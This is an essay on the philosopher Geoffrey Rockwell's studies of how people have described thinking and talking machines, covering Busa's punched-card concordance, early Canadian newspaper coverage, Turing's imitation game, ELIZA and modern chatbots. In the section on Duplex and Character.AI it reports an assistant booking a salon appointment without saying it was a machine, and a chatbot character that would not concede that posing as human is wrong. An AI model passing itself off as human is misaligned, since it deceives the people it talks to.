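# Geoffrey Rockwell on the history of talk about thinking and talking machines

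## Who Geoffrey Rockwell is and what he studies

Geoffrey Rockwell, a professor at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, works in philosophy and digital humanities. Researchers in digital humanities, formerly called humanities computing, use computers to study texts, images and other cultural records, and also study computing as a part of culture. Rockwell builds software for reading texts and writes about the history of computing, especially how people have talked about machines that seem to think.

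Rockwell came to the subject by studying philosophical dialogues, works like Plato's that set out an argument as a conversation. After a philosophy degree at Haverford College in Pennsylvania and three years teaching at an American school in Kuwait, he went to the University of Toronto for graduate school. The curriculum vitae in Ritsumeikan University's *Geoffrey Martin Rockwell* lists his 1995 doctoral thesis as *A Unity of Voices, A Definition of Philosophical Dialogue*. In an interview with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023), he said that the form lets a writer bring different positions together without declaring a winner. He published the book *Defining Dialogue: From Socrates to the Internet* in 2003.

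*Trading Stories*, an oral history by Rockwell, Nyhan and colleagues (2012), records that Rockwell joined Toronto's central computing services in about 1986, first through an Apple scheme for graduate students and from 1989 full time. He did support work, such as helping callers with WordPerfect, and his superiors repeatedly told him not to initiate projects. He and his supervisor, John Bradley, therefore designed text-analysis tools at lunch. They tested them mostly on David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, because Rockwell's thesis was about dialogues. In 1994 McMaster University hired him for what he believes was the first openly advertised humanities computing job in Canada. He has been at Alberta since 2008, according to the University of Alberta's *Geoffrey Rockwell*.

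One of the oldest tools for this kind of reading is the concordance, an alphabetical list of the words in a text, each with its locations and usually some of the words around it. Here are two lines, under the word "machines", from a concordance to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper that comes up again below:

```
section 1   to consider the question, "Can  machines  think?"
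section 6     one will be able to speak of  machines  thinking without expecting
```

The two phrases, five sections apart in the paper, show a question becoming a way of speaking. Compiling such a list by hand for a large body of writing takes a huge amount of work, so the Jesuit scholar Roberto Busa took the writings of Thomas Aquinas to IBM and its punched-card machines. Rockwell has studied the records of that project.

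Rockwell is best known in text analysis for Voyant Tools, a suite of programs for analysing and visualizing texts that he developed with Stéfan Sinclair. CIFAR's *Geoffrey Rockwell* describes the suite as the companion to their book *Hermeneutica* (2016), on how computers can help interpret texts. The two won the Antonio Zampolli Prize, an international award in digital humanities, for the software in 2022.

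His formal posts in AI are more recent. By 2021 he was associate director of AI for Society, a research area at Alberta, according to Linnaeus University's *The Ethics of Datafication and AI*. Amii made him a fellow in 2023, and he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in February 2024. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) has appointed more than 120 of these chairs under Canada's national AI strategy. In the University of Alberta's *Leading researcher aims to create a meeting of minds*, he took his appointment as a sign that the programme was widening, since the early chairs had gone to computer scientists and CIFAR was now looking to fields from ethics to biology.

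A year later, Rockwell joined the research council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*, lists him as one of nine members, alongside two co-directors, and Amii's *Geoffrey Rockwell* also lists the affiliation. The council advises CIFAR on how to run the programme, which covers the risks of advanced AI and ways to detect and reduce them. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), the programme's first guide to priorities was the international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most of the other members come from computer science, AI engineering or policy, and Rockwell's entry is the only one that mentions a philosophy department.

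Throughout his historical work, Rockwell studies how people have described machines that calculate, write or converse, and what those descriptions led them to expect. Parts of this question appear in his projects' stated aims. The Canadian Institute for Research Computing in the Arts (CIRCA), which Rockwell has directed, hosted a project whose ultimate goal was to understand public perceptions of computing in Canada. According to CIFAR, he is now writing a book about the conversations people have about AI and those they can have with chatbots. To follow his work, readers need some background from outside it, on a game, an old program and a new kind of program.

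### Turing's game and his forecast about words

The English mathematician Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", finding it would require a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman to work out which is which. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows them only as X and Y, and sends them questions, ideally by teleprinter. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

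Because the conversation is typed, voice and appearance don't matter, and the machine has to match a person only in what it writes. Its answers don't have to be correct. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is a hundred too low, a mistake a person might well make. Later writers turned the game into the simpler Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Rockwell writes in The Conversation's *ChatGPT chatbots can help us rediscover the rich history of dialogue* that the test's appeal is that it avoids a formal definition of intelligence and draws on something as human as conversation.

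Turing also expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. That capacity was some six thousand times his figure for the Manchester computer of his day, about 165,000 bits. He expected that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

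This forecast is about how people will talk as well as what machines will do, and either part could come true without the other. People might start saying that computers think long before any computer could play the game; newspapers in the 1950s were already writing about "electronic brains". Or people might still refuse to say that a machine thinks, even if it won every time. Something like the second case seems to have happened, and anyone who says that machines think can still expect disagreement. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, by the newsletter writer malm, reports from an anniversary event that language models are now accepted to pass variants of the test routinely, and that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus argued in his keynote there that scaling alone is not intelligence.

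The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay from well before ChatGPT, also takes the prediction to be about how the public will use a word. It accuses Turing of contradicting himself because he rejects common usage as a guide at the start of the paper and then appeals to it. The charge is probably too strong, since Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he could predict that people would stop objecting to a phrase without believing that this made the phrase true. Rockwell's article for The Conversation discusses the game but does not mention the forecast, so it is not evidence that he reads the forecast this way. The reading is still relevant to his material, because checking a forecast about how people talk requires records of how they talked, and old newspapers are one such record.

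### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program that let a person hold a typed conversation with a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He hoped the program would look less marvellous once he explained how it worked, and its workings are easy to follow.

Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me." The program looks up each word, from left to right, in a dictionary of keywords and finds "you". That keyword has a list of patterns, which the program tries in order until one fits. In Weizenbaum's example the pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, and it splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern has a template for the reply, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part. The program puts "hate" there and prints "What makes you think I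 hate you". It never uses the meaning of "hate", so it would handle "admire" the same way.

A few refinements made the program's replies less mechanical. Each keyword had a rank, which mattered when a sentence such as "I know everybody laughed at me" contained both "I" and "everybody". Weizenbaum suggested ranking "everybody" higher, because people who say it usually have someone in mind, so that the program could answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". When the program found no keyword, it gave an empty remark or, under certain conditions, returned to something the user had said earlier. In the sample conversation, it answers the single word "Bullies" with a reply about the boyfriend the user had mentioned near the beginning. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held only about fifty keywords.

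The keywords and rules were in a separate file, the script, and the famous one made the program answer roughly like a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Writers on AI now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a conversing program with more understanding than it has.

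Recent archival work has complicated the view of ELIZA as a mere trick. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how the original code was found in Weizenbaum's archives and run again on an emulator. In their book *Inventing ELIZA*, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that the program was a sophisticated platform and never just the pattern-matching therapist people remember. Weizenbaum's paper partly supports this claim about the program's design, since a new script could give it a new role or even a new language (Welsh and German scripts existed by 1966). The claim doesn't change the account of how the therapist script made its replies.

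Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, rather than giving it such a script. They usually then train it further to answer in conversation. A talk from the think tank Antikythera explains the idea with a table that has a row and a column for each of some 30,000 words. Each cell holds the probability that one word follows another, so "dumpty" has a high probability after "humpty". This table has 900 million cells. Predicting from the previous two words would take 27 trillion, and no table could be large enough to predict from a whole paragraph. A language model replaces the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to improve the predictions.

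So nobody writes a rule for "hate", and the model's reply can contain facts and phrases that the user never typed. In the interview with Amii, Rockwell describes such a model as "predicting what words should come after" and adds that it does not understand as people do. The first claim describes the training correctly, but it is much less clear that the second follows, because predicting well can require a lot of knowledge. Antikythera's speaker gives the example of a sentence about whom "the company" promoted after Ballmer retired. To complete it, a system has to work out that the company is Microsoft and that the successor was Satya Nadella, which it cannot do from counts of common words.

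### The evidence he uses

Rockwell's historical studies draw on three bodies of material. The first is references to computers in Canada's *Globe and Mail*, which he and four colleagues collected and coded for a 2011 conference paper, *Computing in Canada* (Rockwell, Smith and colleagues). The second is archival documents on Busa's concordance, the *Index Thomisticus*. He has also studied the concordance by replication, which means rebuilding an old technical procedure to understand how it worked and how its makers thought. In *The Index Thomisticus as a Big Data Project*, Rockwell and Passarotti (2019) treat the project as something that carries ideas and ask how its leaders conceived and communicated it. The third body of material is conversation, from Plato's dialogues to a chatbot ethics professor that Rockwell set up for users to question.

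| Evidence | Main pieces | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | Rockwell and colleagues, *Computing in Canada*, 2011 | How did a national newspaper present computers to its readers while they were still a novelty? |
| Archival documents, with replication | Rockwell and Passarotti, 2019 | How did the people behind an early text-processing project conceive it and explain it to others, and what work did it take? |
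| Dialogues and chatbots | *Defining Dialogue*, 2003; the article for The Conversation, between late 2022 and early 2024 | What can a conversation do that an essay cannot, and what changes when a machine takes one side of it? |

The table excludes Rockwell's interviews and lectures because they show his opinions, including those on current AI, but do not test them.

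## Newspapers and archives: how early computers were described, 1949 to 1964

### "Electronic brains" in the *Globe and Mail*

Rockwell and colleagues searched the *Globe and Mail*'s online archive for the word "computer" and collected every match to see how newspaper readers first encountered the computer. They combined close reading with content analysis, in which researchers mark each document with fixed codes to count and compare them. Their codes recorded whether an item was news, a feature or a classified advertisement, what its photographs showed, which field the computer served, and whether the people it named were men or women. Another code, for "brain" language, marked items that described the machine as a giant brain. The team developed the codes while reading. When they became interested in gender, they recoded the early stories.

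The earliest match dates from 1897 and refers to a job, since a computer was then a person who calculated. The first mention of a digital computer that the team found is on page 21 of the 31 October 1950 issue, in a report on the annual meeting of Ferranti, a British engineering company. One sentence under the heading "Instruments" mentions that a design team is working with Manchester University on such a machine.

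The next story, from 1951, had two photographs and the headline "Junior Electronic Brain Cost $100,000". It was about UTEC Jr., a trial version of a computer that the University of Toronto was building. According to Spacing's *The story behind the first computer in Canada* (2016), the machine did about 5,000 calculations a second and could run for up to eight hours without a hardware fault. One of its builders remembered that combing your hair could wipe its storage tubes.

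"Strange Music Made By an Electronic Brain" (1957) was about the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet composed with a computer at the University of Illinois. The reporter described "squeaks, squawks, groans and hints of tunes" and said the experiment showed that humans are not alone in being able to compose. Rockwell and colleagues noticed that the newspaper treated music and other humanities uses much as it treated science and engineering. Its stories described a research brain that moved from one field's questions to the next, which they call a "general purpose inquiry engine". The stories usually also featured Calvin Gotlieb, the director of Toronto's computing centre and the expert the newspaper mentioned most often. This range of uses suggests why reporters found the word "brain" handy. Whatever the word implied about understanding, it fitted a machine that, unlike an adding machine, could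 move between kinds of task when someone changed the program.

On 21 May 1964 the paper's women's section ran Michelle Landsberg's full-page feature "Will Computers Replace the Working Girl?" Landsberg warned that automation threatened women in particular, because they did most of the clerical work that machines could take over. Rockwell and colleagues describe how interest and then anxiety grew over these years. The worry about jobs went back at least to 1950, when Josef Kates, who helped build the Toronto machine, said that if the computer enriched one man and created unemployment, "we will have accomplished nothing" (quoted in Spacing).

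Women otherwise barely appear in the early coverage. Advertisements for programmers ran under "Help Wanted Male", and the first story the team found that named a woman appeared in 1960. Its writer discussed her as an exception. Yet Beatrice Worsley was one of the first two people the Toronto centre hired. She helped write the software that let people unfamiliar with code use Ferut, the Ferranti computer the university bought in 1952.

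Rockwell and colleagues published a conference abstract with hardly any counts, so readers cannot tell what share of the articles used "brain" or whether that share changed. They searched one newspaper for one word. Spacing's account shows how much the choice of word can matter. On 18 May 1949, seventeen months before the Ferranti report of October 1950, the *Globe and Mail* announced Toronto's plan for a machine that would compute income taxes, play passable chess and perhaps forecast the weather. The newspaper used the word "computer" then, and U of T Magazine's *Canada’s Information Era Began at U of T* quotes Gotlieb telling it in 1949 about "the computer's great advantage". The Ferranti report was therefore not the newspaper's first. Perhaps the search missed the older stories because text-recognition software had misread the scanned pages, but that is a guess.

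In a story on 16 March 1950, the paper called the Toronto machine a "brain". A search for "computer" can show how often articles with that word also said "brain", but it misses articles that said only "brain". Such articles were probably most common before "computer" became the usual name.

The 1949 coverage also suggests that early reporters were less credulous than their headlines. The newspaper assured readers that the computer was "an aid to, not a substitute for, the human brain" and would do only what it was told. About two years later, it ran the headline "Junior Electronic Brain". The phrase "electronic brain" may often have been just a short name for an unfamiliar object, so it is weak evidence on its own that anyone believed machines thought. Anyone who checks Turing's 1950 forecast against old newspapers has to allow for that.

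The history group at Alberta's CIRCA institute later tried a similar method on three publications from its own campus, adding a code for hype or anxiety. The group's notes are in CIRCA's *Congress 2013* (2013). The first digital computer appeared in the alumni magazine in 1957, under the headline "Electronic Brain Aids University Research", and the student newspaper used the same phrase in 1959. In 1966 a student writer, angry about a computer-made examination timetable, granted that it was efficient but added that an electric chair is efficient too, and wished that someone could build a little mercy into the "stainless steel soul" of the university's computer. That year students could fill in an 80-question survey for a computer dating service called Cupid Computer. The examples suggest that once computers ran registration and examinations, students resented them more for their administrative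 role than as rival minds, though these notes give no counts either.

### McGloin's letter

Early in 1950 Daniel McGloin, who chaired the philosophy department at Loyola University of Los Angeles, wrote to the head of his university about Roberto Busa's proposal to index every word in the works of Thomas Aquinas, including prepositions and conjunctions. McGloin could see the value of an index of philosophical and theological terms, but he thought an index of all the words would never justify the "tremendous mechanical labor" it required. He called the idea "a sort of fetish of scholarship gone wild" and feared that it would deaden Aquinas's thought.

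*Tremendous Mechanical Labor* (Rockwell and Sinclair 2020) takes its title from this letter, now in Busa's archive in Milan. The letter is the only negative reply Rockwell and Sinclair know of. Busa had been asking scholars for letters of support, and Rockwell and Passarotti add that he supplied templates and encouraged supporters to write to IBM. The friendly letters were therefore partly the result of his campaign, whereas McGloin was advising his own superior and had little reason to be polite.

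Busa had a scholarly reason for wanting the small words indexed. He was studying presence in Aquinas through the preposition "in", which Aquinas used for one thing being in another. According to *Literary Data Processing*, a 1957 account of the project by the IBM engineer Paul Tasman, Busa had spent nearly four years on this study, copying thousands of passages on to cards by hand. An index limited to technical terms would have been little help to him.

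### How a phrase card became word cards

IBM's standard card was stiff paper with 80 columns and 12 rows. The holes in one column stood for one character, and an unpunched column stood for a space. A scholar divided the text into phrases short enough to fit, and a clerk punched each phrase onto its own card. For a concordance, Busa also needed a card for each word, because machines could sort those alphabetically.

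In business records kept on cards, a surname always began in the same column, so an operator could set a machine to look there. On a phrase card, only the first word had a known starting column, and no word had a known end. Busa wrote in 1951 that this was the greatest obstacle to using commercial methods on literary texts. His solution was to search the cards column by column, find the ends of words from the blank columns, and copy together all the words that began and ended in the same columns.

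Busa admitted that the work was less simple than his description. To find out how it could have gone, Rockwell and Sinclair worked out a sequence of operations and replicated it in computer code:

1. Sort out the cards with a blank in column 2. Their first word has one letter, so a reproducer, a machine that copies data from one card to another, can copy column 1 on to new cards.
2. From the remaining cards, sort out those with a blank in column 3 and copy columns 1 and 2. Go on in this way until every card has given up its first word.
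3. The next word on each card starts just after the blank. Repeat the search from that column, and continue until no words are left.

Busa's 1951 trial concordance covered Aquinas's poetry, so the illustration below uses three short phrases from hymns traditionally ascribed to him. The example is invented and omits the reference numbers that real phrase cards carried.

```
column    1234567890123456
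card 1    O SALUTARIS
card 2    PANGE LINGUA
card 3    PANIS ANGELICUS
```

| Round | Word starts in column | First blank after it | Cards sorted out | Words copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | O |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 and 3 | PANGE, PANIS |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | SALUTARIS |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 2 | LINGUA |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 3 | ANGELICUS |

PANGE and PANIS go through together because they fill the same five columns. Their cards separate in round 2, and the three phrase cards end up as six word cards. On a full card, words can begin and end in hundreds of combinations of columns, and each combination needs its own sort and machine setting. Rockwell and Sinclair suspect that the operators had to move and keep track of a great many stacks of cards.

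Busa himself described the column-by-column search and the two machines, the sorter and the reproducer. Rockwell and Sinclair reconstructed the exact order of the sorts and the character code, which they think was close to a 48-character IBM set. They built an on-screen punched card so that others could test this guess. By 1958 Busa had also described two other ways to make the word cards. Clerks could punch them directly, or a newer IBM machine, the Cardatype, could help produce them.

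The machines could then alphabetize and count the word cards, but they treated a word only as a run of characters between two spaces. Tasman gives the example of the Latin *cane*, which can be a form of the verb "to sing", of the noun "dog" or of the adjective "grey-haired". A scholar had to separate such cases by hand and group the different forms of each word under one heading.

### The people behind the machines

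In 1962 Busa's team asked IBM for money to finish the concordance sooner, in time for the 1964 New York World's Fair. Rockwell and Sinclair remark that the proposal listed 70 staff for a project that was supposed to show off automation. There were 33 in the machine department, 21 in research, 9 in management and services, and 7 in programming. The team never got the money, so this breakdown is only a plan, although Rockwell and Passarotti also give about 70 as the project's actual peak.

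Rockwell and Sinclair report Tasman's estimate of the savings as a tenth of the time with a fifth of the people, but Tasman counted only scholars. He wrote that indexing all of Aquinas by hand would take 50 scholars 40 years, and that card machines would let 10 scholars do it in about 4. The new method also needed clerks to type every phrase and a second group to type everything again on a checking machine, and his estimate leaves them out.

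The *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas's best-known work, alone produced about 1.6 million word cards, and Tasman estimated that each would pass through a sorter some 20 times. At the sorter's top speed of 60,000 cards an hour, this would take more than 530 hours of continuous running. In 1951 Busa expected to finish in four years, but History of Information dates the completed work, in 56 volumes, to 1980. Part of the delay may be because the finished concordance also covered related authors.

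Most of the machine operators were women, and for decades histories of the project left them out. Terras and Nyhan (2016), in *Father Busa's Female Punch Card Operatives*, report that after Terras posted photographs from the archive online in 2013, people around Gallarate, the town near Milan where the operators had worked, began to recognize the operators. Busa had trained them in his own school. He took only applicants who had never had a job, and after a month of tests he kept one in five. Marco Passarotti, his former student, recalled Busa saying that he chose women because they were more careful than men. He preferred those without Latin, since people who knew it grew confident and made more mistakes.

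Nyhan and Terras, in *Uncovering ‘hidden’ contributions to the history of Digital Humanities*, draw on interviews with ten of these women, recorded in 2014. The training was useful to them. Several went on to punch cards for an early machine-translation project, and companies often hired students before they had finished the course. But Busa's project treated the women as cheap, low-skilled labour and gave them no way to advance beyond keypunch work. Most never learned what the concordance was for. By contrast, a male computer scientist who joined in the 1970s told the interviewers that Busa had explained the project to him. Ten people's memories of events from around half a century earlier cannot represent everyone who worked there, but their account fits the proposal and Tasman's paper, which both separate the scholars from the people at the machines.

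These findings have also changed how historians see Busa, whom many call the founding father of digital humanities. In *New findings and new questions about the origins of Digital Humanities*, Nyhan objects to portraying him as a lone scholar who broke sharply with the past. Her later book on the operators, *Hidden and Devalued Feminized Labour in the Digital Humanities*, places their keypunching within the longer history of concordance making and office work. Rockwell and his co-authors still treat the concordance as the field's first project, but they also give much of their attention to Tasman, the staff and the machines.

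Rockwell and Sinclair think McGloin was right to ask about labour, and right that a fascination with technique can draw attention away from Aquinas. But they think he was wrong to assume that mechanical methods are lifeless, and they call him "a romantic who does not question his own practices". They have a point, since making a concordance by hand was also repetitive work, and women often did it. McGloin's question about usefulness is harder to dismiss. Rockwell and Sinclair answer it partly by pointing to what the techniques later made possible, but they admit that he was judging only their value for the study of Aquinas. Settling that question would require knowing how much scholars of Aquinas have used the 56 volumes.

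### What the public read and what the archive kept

Tasman thought the methods used on Aquinas might begin "a new era of language engineering", with uses in libraries and chemical documentation. Rockwell and Sinclair believe he turned out to be right, but their claim that the project's innovations underlie today's digital media goes further than their archival evidence. The project's influence on the keyword-in-context index, a list that shows each word with the words around it, is better supported. Rockwell and Passarotti cite IBM interviews with Tasman as confirming it.

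While indexing the Dead Sea Scrolls, which have many gaps, Tasman saw that the frequency and order of the surviving words could help a machine fill in missing ones. Language models also learn to supply words from context, though nothing in his paper shows that his work influenced them. When he described phrase cards as symbols that could be "understood by the machine", he meant that the machine could read the holes. Busa's project was about processing language and involved no claim that machines think.

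Newspapers show what the public heard about computers better than the Busa archive does, but they are poor evidence of what it took to run one. The archive preserves cards, flow charts, budgets and an angry letter. It is not neutral either, because Busa arranged it himself and the operators' names were missing until the women and their neighbours supplied them. The archive also complicates the newspapers' account of jobs. In 1964 the *Globe and Mail* warned that computers would take clerical work away from women. At that time, young women in Gallarate were coming to work each day to punch and check cards, because Busa's machines could not process Aquinas's works until someone had typed them in.

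## Dialogues and chatbots: why conversation makes machines seem intelligent

Nobody could hold a conversation with UTEC Jr. or Busa's card sorters, but Rockwell traces a long connection between AI and dialogue in his article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He must have written it within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, since Scoop.it's *Physical and Mental Health* (2023), a page where readers share links, listed it on 10 February 2023.

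### What a dialogue is for

In *Defining Dialogue*, Rockwell treats dialogue as a genre whose popularity rises and falls as the culture of inquiry changes. Plato and Xenophon, who both wrote dialogues featuring Socrates, lived when philosophers preferred the form. By 1779, when Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* appeared, the form had become an exception, useful for delicate subjects on which an author might not want to take a clear position. Hume's three characters disagree about what anyone can know of God, and scholars still argue over which of them, if any, speaks for Hume. Rockwell stressed to Amii that dialogue can leave a dispute without a winner in this way.

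That description fits Hume better than Plato, whose Socrates often does win. It also depends on having one author who writes all the voices and can give each a fair hearing. Someone typing to a chatbot writes only one side, and nobody is responsible for the balance of the conversation.

Rockwell links the old genre to chatbots through Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates shows that he can make fine speeches and then argues that dialogue is better. Rockwell writes that a speech or an essay cannot adapt to its audience, while dialogue engages the listener. He thinks developers might adapt chatbots to do the same. The *Phaedrus* also contains a story about the invention of writing, after which Socrates complains that written words only repeat themselves when you question them. Memorial University Gazette's *Thinking Through Digital Things* (2023), which announced a lecture by Rockwell for 17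 March, mentions this story as a lesson in deciding whether to use a new technique. Socrates' complaint does not apply to a chatbot, since it gives a new answer to a new question. Whether it continues to present several positions, as Hume does, depends largely on what the user asks.

Rockwell tries the idea on a small scale in the article by asking the AI in Lex.page, a writing tool, about dialogue. He prints three of its answers, including one on how Xenophon's Socrates would turn a conversation around to bring out the opposite view. But he prints no follow-up questions, so the answers read more like encyclopedia quotations than one side of a dialogue.

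### Duplex, LaMDA and ChatGPT

After Turing's game and ELIZA, Rockwell's article moves to 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated a voice assistant called Duplex. It telephoned a hair salon and booked an appointment, saying "Um" and "Mm-hmm" but never mentioning that it was a machine. In the lecture slides *Ethics of Datafication*, Rockwell compared Duplex with five principles for voice robots: identity, privacy, consent, human backup and a limited task. He concluded that it failed on identity and consent. He also faulted it on transparency, although Google's engineers had called transparency a key part of the service and promised to experiment with ways to provide it.

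The receptionist in the Duplex call had no warning that the caller might be a machine, whereas an interrogator in Turing's game has agreed to play and knows that one of the players may be a machine.

In 2022, conversations with LaMDA, one of Google's language models, convinced Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, that it might be sentient and so deserve ethical consideration. He said that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. His superiors dismissed the transcripts, and Google put him on paid leave after he went public.

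Rockwell presents Lemoine's reaction as an unsurprising sequel to Duplex, but the receptionist presumably thought she was talking to a person, while Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a program and credited it with a mind anyway. Requiring machines to identify themselves would have helped the receptionist but made no difference to Lemoine. The science writer James Gleick describes a more recent case like Lemoine's in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins published essays about his long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. After showing it a novel he was writing, he told it that it might not know it was conscious, "but you bloody well are!"

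ChatGPT brought such conversations to a mass audience. In early 2024 Rockwell told the University of Alberta that "nobody was paying a lot of attention to AI" until someone developed a large language model and optimized it for dialogue, and that "explosive interest" followed. That timing is roughly right for the general public, but not for governments or companies. Canada had already launched the programme that funds his chair in 2017.

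His remark also suggests that conversation caused ChatGPT's wave of use, which is harder to establish because ChatGPT was also free and could write essays and answer questions far better than older chatbots. Rockwell mentions both changes, calling the new systems "far more literate" and saying that dialogue with them has become "accessible to everyone". Duplex and LaMDA were also built for conversation, but neither set off a comparable wave of use. Few people outside Google could try LaMDA, so conversation without access was not enough. OpenAI had offered developers GPT-3, an earlier language model without ChatGPT's training for conversation, since 2020, and the public mostly ignored it. That supports Rockwell's suggestion, but GPT-3 was also weaker and harder to access, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dialogue.

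### An ethics professor on Character.AI

Rockwell suggested making "a virtue of the availability of these chattering machines", and he tried to do so in his teaching. He created a chatbot ethics professor that anyone could question on Character.AI, where users invent characters and talk to them. According to the University of Alberta, he asked his students to write a series of questions that would lead to a fruitful conversation with it. His own article describes a slightly different task, in which students tried several chatbots and used them to generate dialogues.

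He wanted the students to think about what a dialogue is supposed to do, how to script an effective one and how to judge the result. This would give them a reason to reread ancient dialogues and see how they work as drama. He also proposed that students learn to use chatbots for ideas, alternative approaches and research questions, and then edit the answers into a coherent whole. The dialogue would then have an author, which a casual chat lacks, because a student who plans the questions and edits the answers is responsible for both voices.

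The exercise was also meant to teach distrust. Character.AI warns its users that the characters make everything up, and Rockwell tried and failed to get the professor character he had made to admit that it is unethical to fool people by pretending to be human. The character was therefore doing much the same thing he criticizes in Duplex, except that the website told users what they were dealing with. The lesson plan is interesting, but neither account of the exercise reports how many students took part or what they learned, or compares them with students who read Plato without a chatbot.

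### The ELIZA effect

Rockwell took up the ELIZA effect in a public lecture on 23 March 2023, "The Eliza Effect: Data Ethics for Machine Learning" (University of Alberta, *Annual Public Lecture in Philosophy*, 2023). He discussed it again that December in an interview with the computing scientist Alona Fyshe for Amii. Fyshe worried that chatbots could talk people into believing false things. Rockwell agreed and told a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, who apparently sent Weizenbaum out of the room during a "very personal conversation" with ELIZA. He said evolution has left people inclined to see intelligence in things that may not have it. Fyshe added that dialogue is the key trigger, and Rockwell agreed entirely.

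Neither of them offered evidence that dialogue matters more than other behaviour, and Weizenbaum's earlier work suggests that a machine can seem intelligent without it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) describes a short article Weizenbaum published in 1962 about a program that played the board game gomoku. The program followed a simple strategy but could "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". Weizenbaum proposed, with some sarcasm, to measure an AI programmer's success as the percentage of observers who were fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. This measure applies to a board game as well as to a conversation.

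Shrager also doubts that the illusion comes from any special weakness. He argues that people constantly interpret what others say, and that a program that gives plausible replies benefits from this normal habit. Conversation could still trigger the illusion especially strongly, since each reply gives the user something new to interpret.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Rockwell cites, defined the ELIZA effect in 1995 as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. By this definition, the effect occurs only if the machine understands less than the person thinks it does. Anyone can check this for ELIZA by reading its script, but LaMDA and Claude have no such script. Saying that Lemoine or Dawkins fell for the ELIZA effect therefore assumes that the models did not understand them.

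### The secretary and the "young lady"

Berry and Ciston (2024), who both worked on *Inventing ELIZA*, traced mentions of the secretary through Weizenbaum's writings. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In 1976 he retold the story to show how deeply people became involved with the program.

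Weizenbaum does not say in either passage what she typed. Rockwell's "very personal conversation" is a natural guess, but many people dislike having an employer watch them type, whatever they think of the machine. The story is good evidence that she wanted privacy, but weaker evidence that she thought ELIZA understood her.

Later writers have often confused her with the "young lady" whose conversation about her boyfriend Weizenbaum printed as his main example. They may have been the same person, as someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told the researchers, but Berry and Ciston have considered whether the young lady was a composite of several users. She hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published text. In *Reading ELIZA*, Marino and Berry (2024) found handwritten edits on copies of the conversation, along with a duller conversation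 that Weizenbaum had submitted with the same paper. They don't think he made the famous one up, but because he polished it for readers, it isn't a raw transcript and has something in common with the literary dialogues in Rockwell's thesis.

By August 2024, Berry and Ciston were fairly sure they knew the secretary's name and were debating how to acknowledge her. For almost sixty years, the men who told this famous computing story had not named her, just as the men who told Busa's story had not named the women who worked as his operators.

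### What ELIZA was for

Marino and Berry recount how an archivist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a box during a video call in 2021 and found ELIZA's source code, 411 lines on fanfold paper. The code helped them correct Weizenbaum's description of the program. He had written that ELIZA cut a sentence at a comma or full stop, but they could reproduce the published conversation only if it also cut at "but". In that conversation, the young lady types that the program is "not very aggressive but I think you don't want me to notice that". ELIZA drops everything after "but", so it asks only what makes her think it is not very aggressive. A therapist might choose to respond to the same half of the remark.

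When Rockwell writes that ELIZA "responded like a therapist", he is describing DOCTOR, one of several scripts the program could run. Berry and colleagues found others for teaching mathematics, discussing a poem and parodying Richard Nixon. Rockwell also gives ELIZA as an example of the command line, with which people could "boss around an operating system". This description seems to fit ELIZA only slightly. The program mostly asked questions, although the recovered code shows that a user could type an asterisk, rewrite the script in the middle of a conversation and then carry on talking.

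Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret a machine, with DOCTOR as a demonstration, and never meant to build a chatbot. He points to the title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and to the experiments the paper proposes. Researchers could make ELIZA's replies steadily worse to find out when people stopped believing they were talking to a human, or tell people that they were talking to a machine and ask what they then believed about it. An outline in Weizenbaum's archive also deals with people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

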